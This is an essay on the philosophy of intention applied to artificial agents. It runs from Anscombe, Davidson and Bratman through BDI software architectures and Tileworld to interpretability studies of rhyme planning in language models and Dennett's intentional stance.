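# Can artificial agents have intentions? Wanting, feeling and goals set from outside

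## Thinking, wanting and feeling, and what an intention is

An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, or the aim with which someone does something. A woman who intends to phone her brother tonight has done more than wonder whether to call, and usually more than want to. She has settled the question unless something makes her reconsider. Philosophers of action, who study the difference between doing something and having something happen to you, have argued about intention since Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). They wrote mainly about human beings, but many machines now pursue goals too, and some change their goals as they work. Whether such a machine intends anything depends on what intending requires, and philosophers have never agreed on that.

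### Cognition, conation and affect

Psychologists have traditionally sorted mental states into three groups. Cognition includes states that represent how things are, such as perceiving, remembering and believing. Conation (from the Latin *conari*, to try) includes states that move a creature to act, such as wanting, trying and intending. Affect includes feelings such as pleasure, distress, emotion and mood.

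The division of the mind into thinking, feeling and wanting dates only from the eighteenth century. According to Maher's *Psychology*, a Jesuit textbook, Aquinas had followed Aristotle in contrasting powers of knowing with powers of appetite, and treated emotions as products or aspects of the two. Feeling became a separate category in eighteenth-century Germany, where psychologists explained mental life by a small number of "faculties", or powers of the mind. Johann Nicolas Tetens separated feeling, understanding and will in a book of 1777. According to Leary's *Immanuel Kant and the Development of Modern Psychology* (1982), Kant had that book open in front of him while he was working out the basic concepts of his own philosophy. Kant drew the boundaries more firmly than Tetens had, and his authority spread the division abroad. In Scotland, William Hamilton adopted it under the names knowledge,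 feeling and conation. By 1908 the British psychologist William McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, applied it even to the instincts of insects. He held that every instinctive act involves knowing some object, feeling something about it, and striving towards or away from it.

Fear of a dog shows how thinking, wanting and feeling differ. A man meets a large, loose dog on a footpath. He believes it may bite him, he has an urge to get away, and he feels dread, with a tight chest and a dry mouth. Each of these can occur without the others. A vet may share the belief and calmly step back because of it. Someone with a phobia may feel the dread in front of a dog he knows to be old, toothless and tied to a post. If the man later watches the same dog through a locked window, the dread may return without the urge to run.

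Thinking, wanting and feeling are seldom so separate in ordinary life, and critics have used this to argue against dividing the mind in this way. Kant had already conceded much of this. On Leary's reading, he held that perceptions, concepts and desires all come with some pleasure or pain, and he regarded the faculties as aspects of one mind at work. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce went further in *The Triad in Psychology*. He argued that desire contains pleasure as much as it contains will, so it does not belong under willing alone. He also argued that wishing is not willing at all, and that every emotion and every exercise of will involves some cognition. Maher thought that feeling was not a separate faculty, since he could trace each feeling either to the pleasant or painful side of an act of knowing or to appetite.

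These objections count heavily against dividing the mind into three compartments, but much less against asking three questions about any mental state, however mixed: what it represents, what it moves the creature to do, and how it feels. The man's fear is a single episode, but part of it would be false if the dog were harmless, while the tightness in his chest can't be true or false. For machines, the questions matter more than the compartments because an engineer might build something to which one question applies and another doesn't.

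### Direction of fit

A belief and a desire can have the same content. If one person believes that the door is shut and another wants it to be shut, the content of both states is "the door is shut". Philosophers say the two states differ in their direction of fit, meaning that a belief should change to match the world, whereas the world should change to match a desire.

The idea goes back to a story of Anscombe's, retold in Sobel and Copp's *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001). A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man's purchases differ from his list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they differ from the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. This is so even if the two lists have the same words on them. The detective's list works like a belief and the shopper's like a desire.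 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the same contrast to separate cognitive attitudes, such as believing, suspecting and expecting, from conative ones, such as desiring and wishing. The contrast also explains why people call beliefs true or false but desires satisfied or unsatisfied.

Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a description of what the states do. Let *p* stand for any state of affairs. When someone has a perception with the content that not-*p*, a belief that *p* tends to disappear, while a desire that *p* tends to persist and disposes them to bring *p* about. For example, someone who believes a door is shut stops believing it when they see it open, but someone who wants it shut still wants that and gets up to shut it.

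Sobel and Copp found beliefs and desires that don't fit Smith's test. Nicole is certain that God exists, and her belief stays just as firm even though she grants that the evil in the world makes it look otherwise. Sue supports a football team only while it wins, so her desire for its victory fades when she sees it losing. Their deeper objection is that Smith's test is circular. A driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles but keeps believing that the road is dry, because he takes the appearance to be an illusion. People give up a belief because of a perception only when they accept the perception as accurate, which is itself a belief. Versions based on how states *ought* to change, as Anscombe's seems to be, have a similar problem, because they must first explain why some states can be true and others can only be satisfied.

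This is a good argument against trying to define belief and desire from scratch by their direction of fit. The contrast can still sort clear cases, which is how this section uses it. But the choice between the two versions will matter for machines. Smith's version mentions only causal relations, so anything with the right internal organisation could satisfy it. The other version applies only to something that can be *mistaken*, and it is harder to say whether a device can make a mistake or can only fail to do what its owner wants.

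### Wanting and intending

Desires and intentions share a direction of fit, so some other feature must distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make some; until she does, she finds the thought of tea pleasant and its absence unpleasant, and her mind keeps returning to it. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is just to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. The definition includes belief because people can be disposed to do things they don't want to do, as a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter. Rival theories define desire in terms of pleasure, or the appearance of goodness, instead of action.

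Whichever theory is right, a person can want incompatible things. Nora may want to spend all of August in Norway and also all of it in Greece, knowing that she cannot do both, without being confused. If she *intends* to do both, she has made a mistake and needs to give up at least one of the plans. Sobel and Copp also note that conflicting desires can persist together indefinitely, whereas a new desire not to visit Paris has some tendency to displace an existing intention to go there.

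Intentions also constrain a person in a way that desires do not. If Nora settles on Norway and believes that she cannot go without renewing her passport, she must either come to intend to renew it or give up the trip. If she merely liked the idea of going, she would not have to do either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a man who wants clean teeth and believes that getting them requires a trip to the dentist. He can want and believe this for years before he intends to go and sets off. A stronger desire would not necessarily change this, since even a person's strongest desire can leave open the question of what to do. People can also wish for things they believe to be impossible, such as never having been born, but on Davidson's later view they cannot intend them.

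The demand for consistency has awkward cases. A student may sensibly apply for two scholarships that the rules forbid anyone to hold together, hoping to win one of them. Michael Bratman, the philosopher who did most to separate intention from desire, would say that the student intends only to *try* for each. Others reply that the student does intend to win each one, and that the demand for consistency can be outweighed. Both sides accept that the demand applies to intentions but not to desires.

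Even so, philosophers broadly agree that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). This is "want" in the thin sense in which trying to get something is a sign of wanting it. A man who goes to a funeral out of duty may not feel like going, but his going shows that he wants to in this sense.

### Three uses of "intention", and intentionality

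The English word "intention" and its related forms have three main uses. The first is intention for the future, as when a man intends in January to repaint his kitchen in the spring. The second is the aim with which someone acts, as when he drags the fridge across the floor in April with the intention of reaching the wall behind it. The third distinguishes what someone does intentionally, such as dragging the fridge, from what he does by accident, such as scratching the tiles.

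The different uses of "intention" do not always apply together. Someone can intend to paint and have done nothing about it, not even bought a brush; Davidson called this pure intending. A woman who drums her fingers on a table may do so intentionally and with no further aim. People also do some things intentionally that are not part of what they are trying to achieve. In an example adapted from Anscombe, a man paid to pump water into a house's cistern learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping for the money. Many philosophers would say that he poisons the household intentionally, although their deaths serve no purpose of his.

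Whether someone acts intentionally also depends on how we describe the act. Suppose a householder flips a switch, lights up the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Anscombe and Davidson both hold that this is a single event with several descriptions. It is intentional when described as flipping the switch or lighting the room, but unintentional when described as alerting the burglar.

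Anscombe thought it implausible that the word has three separate meanings, and most later writers have looked for what unites its uses. The majority start with a mental state, the one the man is in during January, and use it to explain the rest. Anscombe's followers start with intentional action and treat the January intention as an early stage of it. To find intentions in a machine, the majority would therefore look for an inner state that exists before the behaviour and helps to produce it, while Anscombe's followers would look at how the behaviour itself fits together and whether the machine can explain it.

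Intention is often confused with *intentionality*, a technical term for aboutness, the property of being directed at something. Franz Brentano revived the term from medieval philosophy in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage in which he wrote that every mental phenomenon has an object. In love someone loves something, and in judgement someone affirms or denies something. An intention has intentionality because it is about an action. The belief that whales are mammals also has intentionality, though it isn't an intention, and so does a street map of Lisbon, though a map has no mind. Proving that a program's internal states are about cities or chess positions would therefore not settle whether the program intends anything.

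### Davidson's account and its rivals

Most other explanations of acting for a reason start from Davidson's. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. Davidson explains the trip by Larry's pro-attitude (a broad term for desires, urges and other favourable attitudes) and his belief that going to Gus will get him what he wants. Davidson called this pair a primary reason, and his distinctive claim was that it also *causes* the action.

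Davidson argues for the claim by adding a second desire. Suppose that Larry also likes cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. This desire and belief would justify the visit from Larry's point of view just as well as the haircut pair, but we can stipulate that he went only for the haircut. Davidson could see no way to mark the difference except to say that the haircut pair caused the visit and the soda pair did not. Philosophers still treat this as a challenge that any non-causal theory has to answer. Some answer it with counterfactuals, saying that Larry would have gone even if Gus had run out of soda, but would have stayed at home if Gus had stopped cutting hair.

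In 1963 Davidson thought that primary reasons made a separate state of intention unnecessary. He changed his mind because of pure intending. The man in January has an intention, but there is not yet any action for his reasons to cause. By 1978 Davidson was describing intention as an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable.

The most serious problem for the causal theory came from Davidson's own examples. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused the very movement they gave him reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also come after the agent has acted. A man shoots at his enemy and misses,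 but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally, but it would be odd to say that he killed his enemy intentionally.

The desire and the belief must therefore cause the act *in the right way*, but it is hard to say what the right way is without relying on the word "intentionally". One suggestion is that the intention must cause the movement directly, without an attack of nerves in between. But every human action has intermediate causes in the nervous system, so banning them all would rule out too much. A more promising idea is that the movement must be sensitive to circumstances. Had the rope been sticky, a climber who was letting go on purpose would have opened his hands differently, while the unnerved climber's hands would have slackened just as they did. Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the agent's purpose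 guides it while it is happening, whatever started it. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser deal with the case of the pigs by requiring that events roughly follow the agent's plan. Some philosophers think the problem is hopeless, and Davidson himself doubted that anyone could complete the analysis.

Sensitivity and guidance seem the best of these repairs. But an autopilot also guides its movement, by continuously correcting it towards a target. So if guidance is what makes a caused movement intentional, a machine can meet that condition, and the dispute is then over whether what guides the machine is a desire or a belief at all.

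Bratman holds that an intention is a distinct state that can't be reduced to any combination of desire and belief. On his view, it is a commitment within a plan that is usually incomplete. The agent keeps to this commitment without constantly reconsidering it, and reasons from it about what else to do.

Hector-Neri Castañeda held that intending differs from believing in what the person thinks. The content of an intention is a practical thought in the first person, roughly "I to leave", and only someone who can think of himself as himself can have it. It is not a proposition, such as that a certain man will leave, which anyone could believe.

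For Anscombe, an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The agent can answer because she knows what she is doing without watching herself do it. Anscombe denied that this knowledge, or the intention, is a separate event that causes the action.

### Systems that pursue goals

Whether machines act depends on how broadly one uses the word. In the loosest sense, a fire acts on a log. In the narrow sense, which is the usual one in philosophy according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and the other things it does count as actions because they derive from something intentional. A broad concept between these two came out of work on simple organisms. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that a minimal agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings,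 initiate changes in its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by its own norms. A single living cell can meet these conditions without having beliefs or desires.

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, applied both concepts to artificial systems and found neither of much use, because no system met the narrow one and every system met the broad one. He proposed degrees of agency in between. Both findings depend on a disputable step. Longin argued that machines fail to meet the narrow concept because programmers supply whatever meaning the machines' states have, but that is one of the points at issue. He argued that they meet the broad concept because each system works towards some target, such as a lower error score. But Barandiaran and colleagues were sceptical about artificial cases, and their condition requires norms that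 the system itself generates. An error score chosen by an engineer is not obviously such a norm.

A thermostat shows that pursuing a goal, in the bare sense, doesn't settle whether something has intentions. It has a reading, which changes to match the room, and a setting, which the boiler changes the room to match, so it has both directions of fit. If someone opens a window in winter, the boiler burns for longer. The thermostat therefore also meets McDougall's test, which held that only a mind strives harder when it meets an obstacle, while a mechanical process simply stops. Yet hardly anyone concludes that the thermostat intends to warm the room, so either these tests are too weak or they were only ever meant for creatures already known to have minds.

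A chess program represents positions, compares long sequences of moves and gives up a knight in order to open a line against the king. We use "in order to" to state the aim with which someone acts, and it is hard to describe the program's play without it. Yet many such programs start a new search every turn. They may keep old calculations, but nothing commits them to an attack they began two moves earlier, and they have no other goal that could compete with winning.

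A language agent is a program in which a language model plans and acts through tools, usually with a stored memory. If a user asks one to arrange a trip to a conference, it may write a list of steps, book a flight, find that the airline has cancelled it, change the list and start looking at trains. If the user asks why it is looking at trains, it will give the cancellation as its reason. The list resembles Bratman's partial plan, and the stated reason resembles Anscombe's answer to "Why?" Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, a condition that excludes cats and chess programs but that a language agent at least appears to meet. It is unclear, though, whether the list is a commitment or only more text for the model to continue, and whether the stated reason comes from knowledge of what the agent is doing or is only the explanation a person would probably give.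 The goal also came from the user, and the agent may feel nothing about whether it succeeds.

An observer could know every one of these facts about the agent's behaviour and still not know whether it intends to get the user to the conference, because theories of intention differ over what must be added to the pursuit of a goal:

- a desire and a belief that cause the behaviour in the right way (Davidson);
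- a commitment that the agent holds to over time and reasons from within a plan (Bratman);
- nothing hidden, only behaviour that one explains and predicts best by crediting the system with intentions (interpretationism, whose best-known defender is Daniel Dennett);
- the ability to think of oneself as oneself (Castañeda), or to know without observation what one is doing and why (Anscombe);
- ends that belong to the agent and not merely to its makers or users;
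- feeling, so that success or failure matters to the agent itself.

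## The view that an intention is a commitment within a plan

Michael Bratman gave the fullest statement of this view in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He started from the fact that people have little time to think, and much of what they want takes days or years to bring about. Anyone who reopened every decision whenever she had a spare moment would finish very little, so people decide some matters in advance and then mostly leave those decisions alone. For Bratman, the resulting state is an intention because of the role it plays in a person's later thinking and acting. The theory doesn't specify what the state is made of or how it feels. In 1988 Bratman and two AI researchers, David Israel and Martha Pollack, turned the theory into a design for a machine.

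### What an intention does

Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, illustrates the theory with someone who has to feed a family of four for a weekend. Once she settles on pasta for Saturday's lunch, she stops weighing it against the alternatives. Like Nora with her passport, she must also arrange the means, so she forms a second intention to go to the grocery store. She no longer considers options that conflict with the plan. If a neighbour invites her out on a boat that Saturday, she says she is busy, without working out how much she would enjoy it. The plan is also partial. She intends to buy cheese but hasn't decided how much, and it doesn't matter whether she puts the oil or the pasta in the trolley first.

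Bratman used the same functions to separate what people intend from what they merely expect. He compared two wartime bombers who attack a munitions factory next to a school. Both are certain that the children will die. One wants the deaths, because he hopes to terrorise the enemy into surrender, while the other wants only to destroy the factory. The first bomber has to work out how to make sure the children die. If he considers moving troops and learns that this would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, he has to drop the idea. The second bomber has no such reason to drop it. Though both expect the deaths, they differ in what they must plan for, rule out and keep track of. An observer could look for these differences in a machine, whereas a causal definition by Ward and colleagues depends on whether an agent would have acted differently had the outcome been guaranteed.

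### Why a belief and a desire are not enough

Bratman's case against reducing intention to belief and desire is clearest where a person has no preference. Suppose a woman driving home has time to stop at only one of two bookshops, and nothing she believes or wants favours either. She picks the first, and from then on she thinks about which lane to be in and where to turn to get there. Her desire to visit the other shop is just as strong, but it doesn't prompt any such planning. Bratman argued that a desire only influences conduct, in competition with other desires, while an intention controls it. Unless the driver reconsiders, she will act on her intention when the time comes.

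Reductionists reply that the right combination of beliefs and desires could play the same role as intentions. Michael Ridge, for example, suggested that intending to do something is roughly wanting to do it, having no stronger conflicting desire, and wanting to stop deliberating about it. This proposal is consistent with most of what Bratman said about how intentions behave, but differs from his view on what they consist of. Cariani argues that someone designing a machine does not need to settle that disagreement. If mere desires and intentions play different roles in the program, that is reason enough to treat them separately. This seems right for engineering, but it also means that finding a separate store of intentions in a machine is no evidence against reductionism.

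### The belief-desire-intention cycle

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture is a design for software agents that stores beliefs, desires and adopted plans separately. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff published a simple control loop for such agents in 1995. Suppose that an office robot has to take a parcel to a room on the far side of the building. Its program repeats these steps:

1. It generates options. The program reads a queue of recent events, finds the request for a delivery, and looks up plans that would meet it. There are two, a west route through a door and a longer east route.
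2. It deliberates, and selects the west route because it is shorter.
3. It adds the west route to its stored intentions. The route is a partial plan, with no details about how to steer round people in the corridor.
4. It executes the next step, and the robot rolls towards the door.
5. It collects new events. The camera shows a cleaner's trolley blocking the door.
6. It drops whatever it has achieved. The parcel is still on board, so the delivery stays on the list.
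7. It drops whatever it believes to be impossible. If the program concludes that the robot can't get through the door, it deletes the west route but keeps the goal of delivering the parcel, and the next pass through the loop offers the east route.

A trolley blocking the west route is a harder case than a bricked-up door, because the cleaner may move the trolley in a minute. The agent has not finished the route, but finishing it is still possible. Rao and Georgeff distinguished three policies for keeping an intention. A *blindly* committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, so it would wait at the bricked-up door for ever. A *single-minded* agent also gives up when it believes success is impossible. An *open-minded* agent does the same, and also gives up when it no longer has the goal that the intention served.

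Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had already tried to define commitment in formal logic, in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their basic notion was the persistent goal, which an agent has if it wants something to become true, believes that it isn't true yet, and will not give up the goal before coming to believe either that it has become true or that it never will. They introduced the problem with a story about a household robot that is repeatedly repaired by its manufacturer. At first the robot agrees to bring its owner a beer but wanders off to do something else. After a repair, it is so committed that it brings the beer even though the owner has changed his mind. After another repair, the owner asks for the last beer in the house, and the robot smashes the bottle, explaining that it may drop any commitment that has become impossible. A rule that lets an agent drop impossible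 commitments therefore needs a second rule that forbids the agent from deliberately making them impossible.

### When to reopen a decision

None of these policies covers the trolley, or a better opportunity that turns up halfway through a delivery. The 1988 design by Bratman, Israel and Pollack handles such cases with a *filter override*. A filter removes options that conflict with existing plans, and the override lets some of them back in for consideration. Cariani stresses that reopening a decision is not the same as changing it. In his example, someone has booked a trip to New York for a musical when a favourite artist announces a concert near Washington. The override puts the concert back on the list of options, but further thought may still favour the musical.

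The override has to take less work than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything all the time. The override will therefore make mistakes, because if it could always predict what deliberation would decide, the agent wouldn't need to deliberate.

Bratman and his colleagues left the contents of the override blank. Pollack and Marc Ringuette filled it in for Tileworld, a simulated grid that they meant as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office. The agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes, and new holes keep appearing. In one version the agent deliberates by estimating a value for each hole:

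*value = points ÷ (distance to the hole + twice the sum of the distances from the hole to the tiles it needs)*

The override depends only on points: it reopens the decision when a new hole is worth more than the current one by some margin *v*. Suppose *v* is 3 and the agent is heading for a 4-point hole two steps away, with a tile one step from the hole. A new 6-point hole appears, and the agent ignores it. Then an 8-point hole appears ten steps away, with its nearest tile five steps from the hole. The difference is 4, so the agent deliberates. The old hole scores 4 ÷ (2 + 2) = 1 and the new one scores 8 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.4, so the agent keeps heading for the old hole.

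David Kinny and Georgeff tried a simpler approach and made their agents reconsider at fixed intervals. Agents that always finished a task before reconsidering did best when the grid changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating, but agents that reconsidered at every time step did best when it changed very fast. How firmly an agent should hold to its intentions therefore depends on how quickly its surroundings change, though Cariani thinks a good rule for reconsidering should respond to what has changed and not just to the passing of time.

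Cariani wanted a rule that would work outside Tileworld. An obvious candidate is to reopen a decision whenever an alternative is sufficiently more desirable overall. But judging overall desirability is most of what deliberation does, so the override would save almost nothing. He proposes checking the separate factors that make an option desirable, such as points or distance, and only those that the agent knows at little or no cost. If *d* is one of these known factors and *t* is the threshold for it, the agent should reconsider when, for at least one factor,

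*d*(alternative) − *d*(current plan) > *t*.

The alternative must also serve the same purpose as the current plan. A new way of reaching the room is an alternative to the west route, but a request to recharge tonight is not.

Suppose the robot applies this rule to the trolley with a threshold of four minutes. The west route normally takes two minutes and the east route five. If the robot estimates that the trolley will block the west route for ten minutes, that route will now take twelve. The east route would save seven minutes, so the robot reopens the decision. If it expects the trolley to move within a minute, it waits. In both cases, the robot considers only how to deliver the parcel. Its final goal of delivering parcels stays fixed, though some agents revise their final goals as well.

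Cariani's rule takes little computation, as required, but checking factors one at a time can lead to two kinds of error. An alternative that is slightly better in every respect may fall below every threshold, so the robot never considers it and has no sign that it missed a better plan. A shortcut down a flight of stairs, on the other hand, may be so much quicker that it triggers deliberation, even though a robot with wheels has to reject it. This second error is less serious because it wastes only a little time. Cariani calls for simulations that compare his rule with its rivals.

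### Intentions without a stored list

BDI programs keep their intentions in a list, and nothing in a brain obviously resembles such a list. Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, built intentions out of simulated neural activity. Their agent is a simulated vehicle with an arm, and its world contains tall coloured blocks that serve as paint buckets and small cubes that serve as canvases. The agent learns by experiment which colour results from putting each paint on each canvas, and it has a fixed desire to produce a certain colour.

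Activity in the model spreads over scales such as colour or position. At each point on a scale, activity drifts towards a low resting level, while input from the sensors or from other parts of the network raises it. Once activity at a point passes a threshold, it excites nearby points and inhibits those further away. This produces a peak that can stay in place despite noise and distraction, and can sometimes outlast the input that started it.

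An intention to drive somewhere is a stable state of this kind. It powers the movement and sends a prediction of the result to a separate *condition of satisfaction* unit. When perception matches the prediction, this unit becomes active and shuts the intention down. In one run the vehicle recalled where it had seen a yellow bucket, drove there and collected paint. It then tried to recall a suitable canvas but had never seen one, so a failure signal ended the attempt and started a search. The first object of the right colour turned out to be a bucket, so the search resumed until the vehicle found a canvas and painted it.

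The model gives direction of fit a physical meaning. A perception and its fulfilment can be the same peak, but an intention must exist before what it aims at, so its fulfilment needs a separate signal. That separate signal also distinguishes the vehicle from a thermostat, whose setting stays the same however often the room reaches it. The model shows much less about how plans constrain one another. Tekülve and Schöner describe their treatment of advance planning as somewhat rudimentary and the agent's goals as "entirely trivial and static". The vehicle never has to give up one project because it has committed itself to another, which is the kind of constraint that Bratman thought made intentions useful.

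### Planning ahead in language models

Language models are not designed with a separate component for intentions. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers can wrap a BDI loop around a model, or have it write a plan and reread it at every step, and the whole system may then keep to the plan. Researchers have also used rhyming verse to test whether the model itself ever settles on something before writing it, because the rhyming word comes at the end of a line and the words before it have to lead up to it.

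Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

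The team trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made up of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed "rabbit" at the line break in the original model, the line ended in "habit". When they suppressed both words and added "green", it tended to end in "green", which doesn't rhyme. Making the same change at any other token did not affect the ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

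The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for making comparisons, which helped produce "like", and suppressing "rabbit" changed the phrasing to suit "habit". This is the most interesting result for Bratman's theory, since the model was choosing words that would lead to a particular ending. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their method missed some, or the model doesn't always plan.

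Other models might rhyme more simply, by writing most of the second line without a plan and then using the end of the first line to choose a rhyming word. Altering such a model's record of the first line would also change the rhyme, so an intervention that changes the rhyme doesn't always reveal a plan.

Three studies in 2026 tried to tell these possibilities apart in models whose internals anyone can inspect. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 such models. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it at the end of the first line to push the models towards the second rhyme. One model then wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". The team next removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the ending.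 It supplied the right rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line were already leading to that rhyme. The team concluded that planning occurs even in models with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They asked models from the Qwen-3 family to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an" only because "accountant" follows it. The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right when the coming noun required it, and suppressing its features for that noun made it do worse.

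Hanna and Ameisen could switch the rhyme of a couplet about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the altered lines prepared for the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. This conflicts with the results of Maar and colleagues, whose 23 models included some from the same family. Unlike Maar and colleagues, Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they measured how well the line prepared for it, which could have hidden a weak effect. Both teams found more planning in larger models.

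*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether a model looks ahead or looks back. Ma and Rui copied the internal state at a single position from a poem with one rhyme into a poem with another. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, copying the state at the line break switched the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. In every other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, this had almost no effect, while copying the state at the rhyming word usually switched the rhyme. Many of these models still had readable information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but they did not use it. The estimates rest on only five pairs of poems and three families of models, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is large.

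So some language models choose words to fit a later word they have planned. That falls well short of a Bratman-style intention. At the line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active, which looks more like having two options than having settled on one. The experiments also don't show whether a planned word resists reconsideration, because forcing "green" into the model overrides whatever was there instead of giving the model a good reason to change. A better test would supply such a reason halfway through the line and vary how good it was. The plan also lasts for only one line, and the models in these studies are small compared with the strongest ones of 2026.

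### Is "intention" only a label?

Programmers can name the parts of a program whatever they like. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave their procedures names such as "understand" and then took the names as evidence of what the procedures did. He recommended calling such a procedure something like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. There is the same reason to be suspicious of the delivery robot's list of intentions.

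A functionalist, who holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, can accept McDermott's challenge because the functionalist argument doesn't depend on what the list is called. If we rename the list "G0034", the robot still ignores conflicting options, looks for ways to carry out what is on the list, and keeps going after an interruption. If we delete the list, the robot stops doing these things.

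The functional view can also imply that a system lacks intentions even though people naturally describe it as having them. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell lists nine things that people expect of intentions and checks whether they hold for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo has the skill to carry out its moves, and it reports what it is doing, if only because making a move also reports it. But it makes each move in isolation. It stores no decisions for later, has no commitments beyond the current move, and has no long-term strategy to monitor.

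The same list shows how limited the robot's intentions are. People expect an agent to know that it is carrying out its intention. In one of Bridewell's examples, Amelia means to give away an old coat, can't find it, and takes a box of other things to the donation centre, not knowing that her mother has put the coat in the box. She donates the coat, as she intended to, but she doesn't do so intentionally. The BDI cycle doesn't guarantee the awareness that Amelia lacks. Bridewell asks researchers who claim that a system has intentions to name the functions they mean and explain why those are enough. He also expects the list to keep growing, and if it does, a functionalist can't say in advance how much a machine must do to have intentions.

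A deeper difficulty is that the role of an intention involves other mental states. The robot's list counts as a list of intentions only if it works with beliefs and desires, and a sceptic will say that "belief" and "desire" are just labels too. The functionalist has to defend belief, desire and intention together, by pointing to how the robot's cameras and wheels connect these states to the corridors it moves through. This defence is reasonable for a robot but harder to give for a program that only handles text.

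The requirement that intentions be consistent is also hard to apply to a machine. If the robot's filter breaks and it commits itself to being in two rooms at once, its engineers will call this a bug, because the robot isn't doing what they built it to do. It is much less clear that the robot has been irrational by any standard of its own. Bratman's theory explains what intentions add to the beliefs and desires that people were already assumed to have. He did not mean it to settle whether something without beliefs or desires could acquire intentions by copying the way they work.

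## The view that intentions are read from behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever mental states best explain and predict its behaviour. On this view, belief, desire and intention are parts of a single explanation of what the delivery robot does, and the robot has all three if that explanation works well enough. Nobody has to find a list of intentions inside the robot or first prove that its beliefs are real beliefs. Davidson held a version of this view, but Daniel Dennett's version is the one most often applied to machines.

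### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. Someone taking the *physical stance* would calculate it from the voltages in the circuits. Someone taking the *design stance* would trace the steps of the program, assuming that the machine works as designed. A human opponent has no time for either, so she takes the *intentional stance*. She assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and works out what a rational player would do.

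People use the same method on each other. They work out what someone ought to believe, given what she has seen and heard, and what she ought to want, given her needs, and expect her to act accordingly. Dennett's distinctive claim was that having beliefs, desires and intentions consists in being reliably predictable in this way. In *Precis of the Intentional Stance* (1988), he wrote that any such system has them "whatever its innards".

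This can make minds sound like a convenient fiction, which Dennett denied. In an essay in *The Intentional Stance*, he imagined a contest between a human and a Martian who can predict all human behaviour from physics alone. They watch a woman take a phone call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by tracking an enormous number of particles, and can't understand how the human did it with so little information. The husband could have taken several routes and stopped at several shops. Someone who knew only the physics would miss the pattern these possibilities share, which Dennett thought was real.

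The intentional stance is so easy to adopt that it could apply to everything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there. Dennett answered that this predicts nothing about the lectern that we didn't already know. But he was willing to take the stance towards a thermostat, and say that it closes its switch because it "wants" the room warmer and "thinks" that closing the switch will achieve this.

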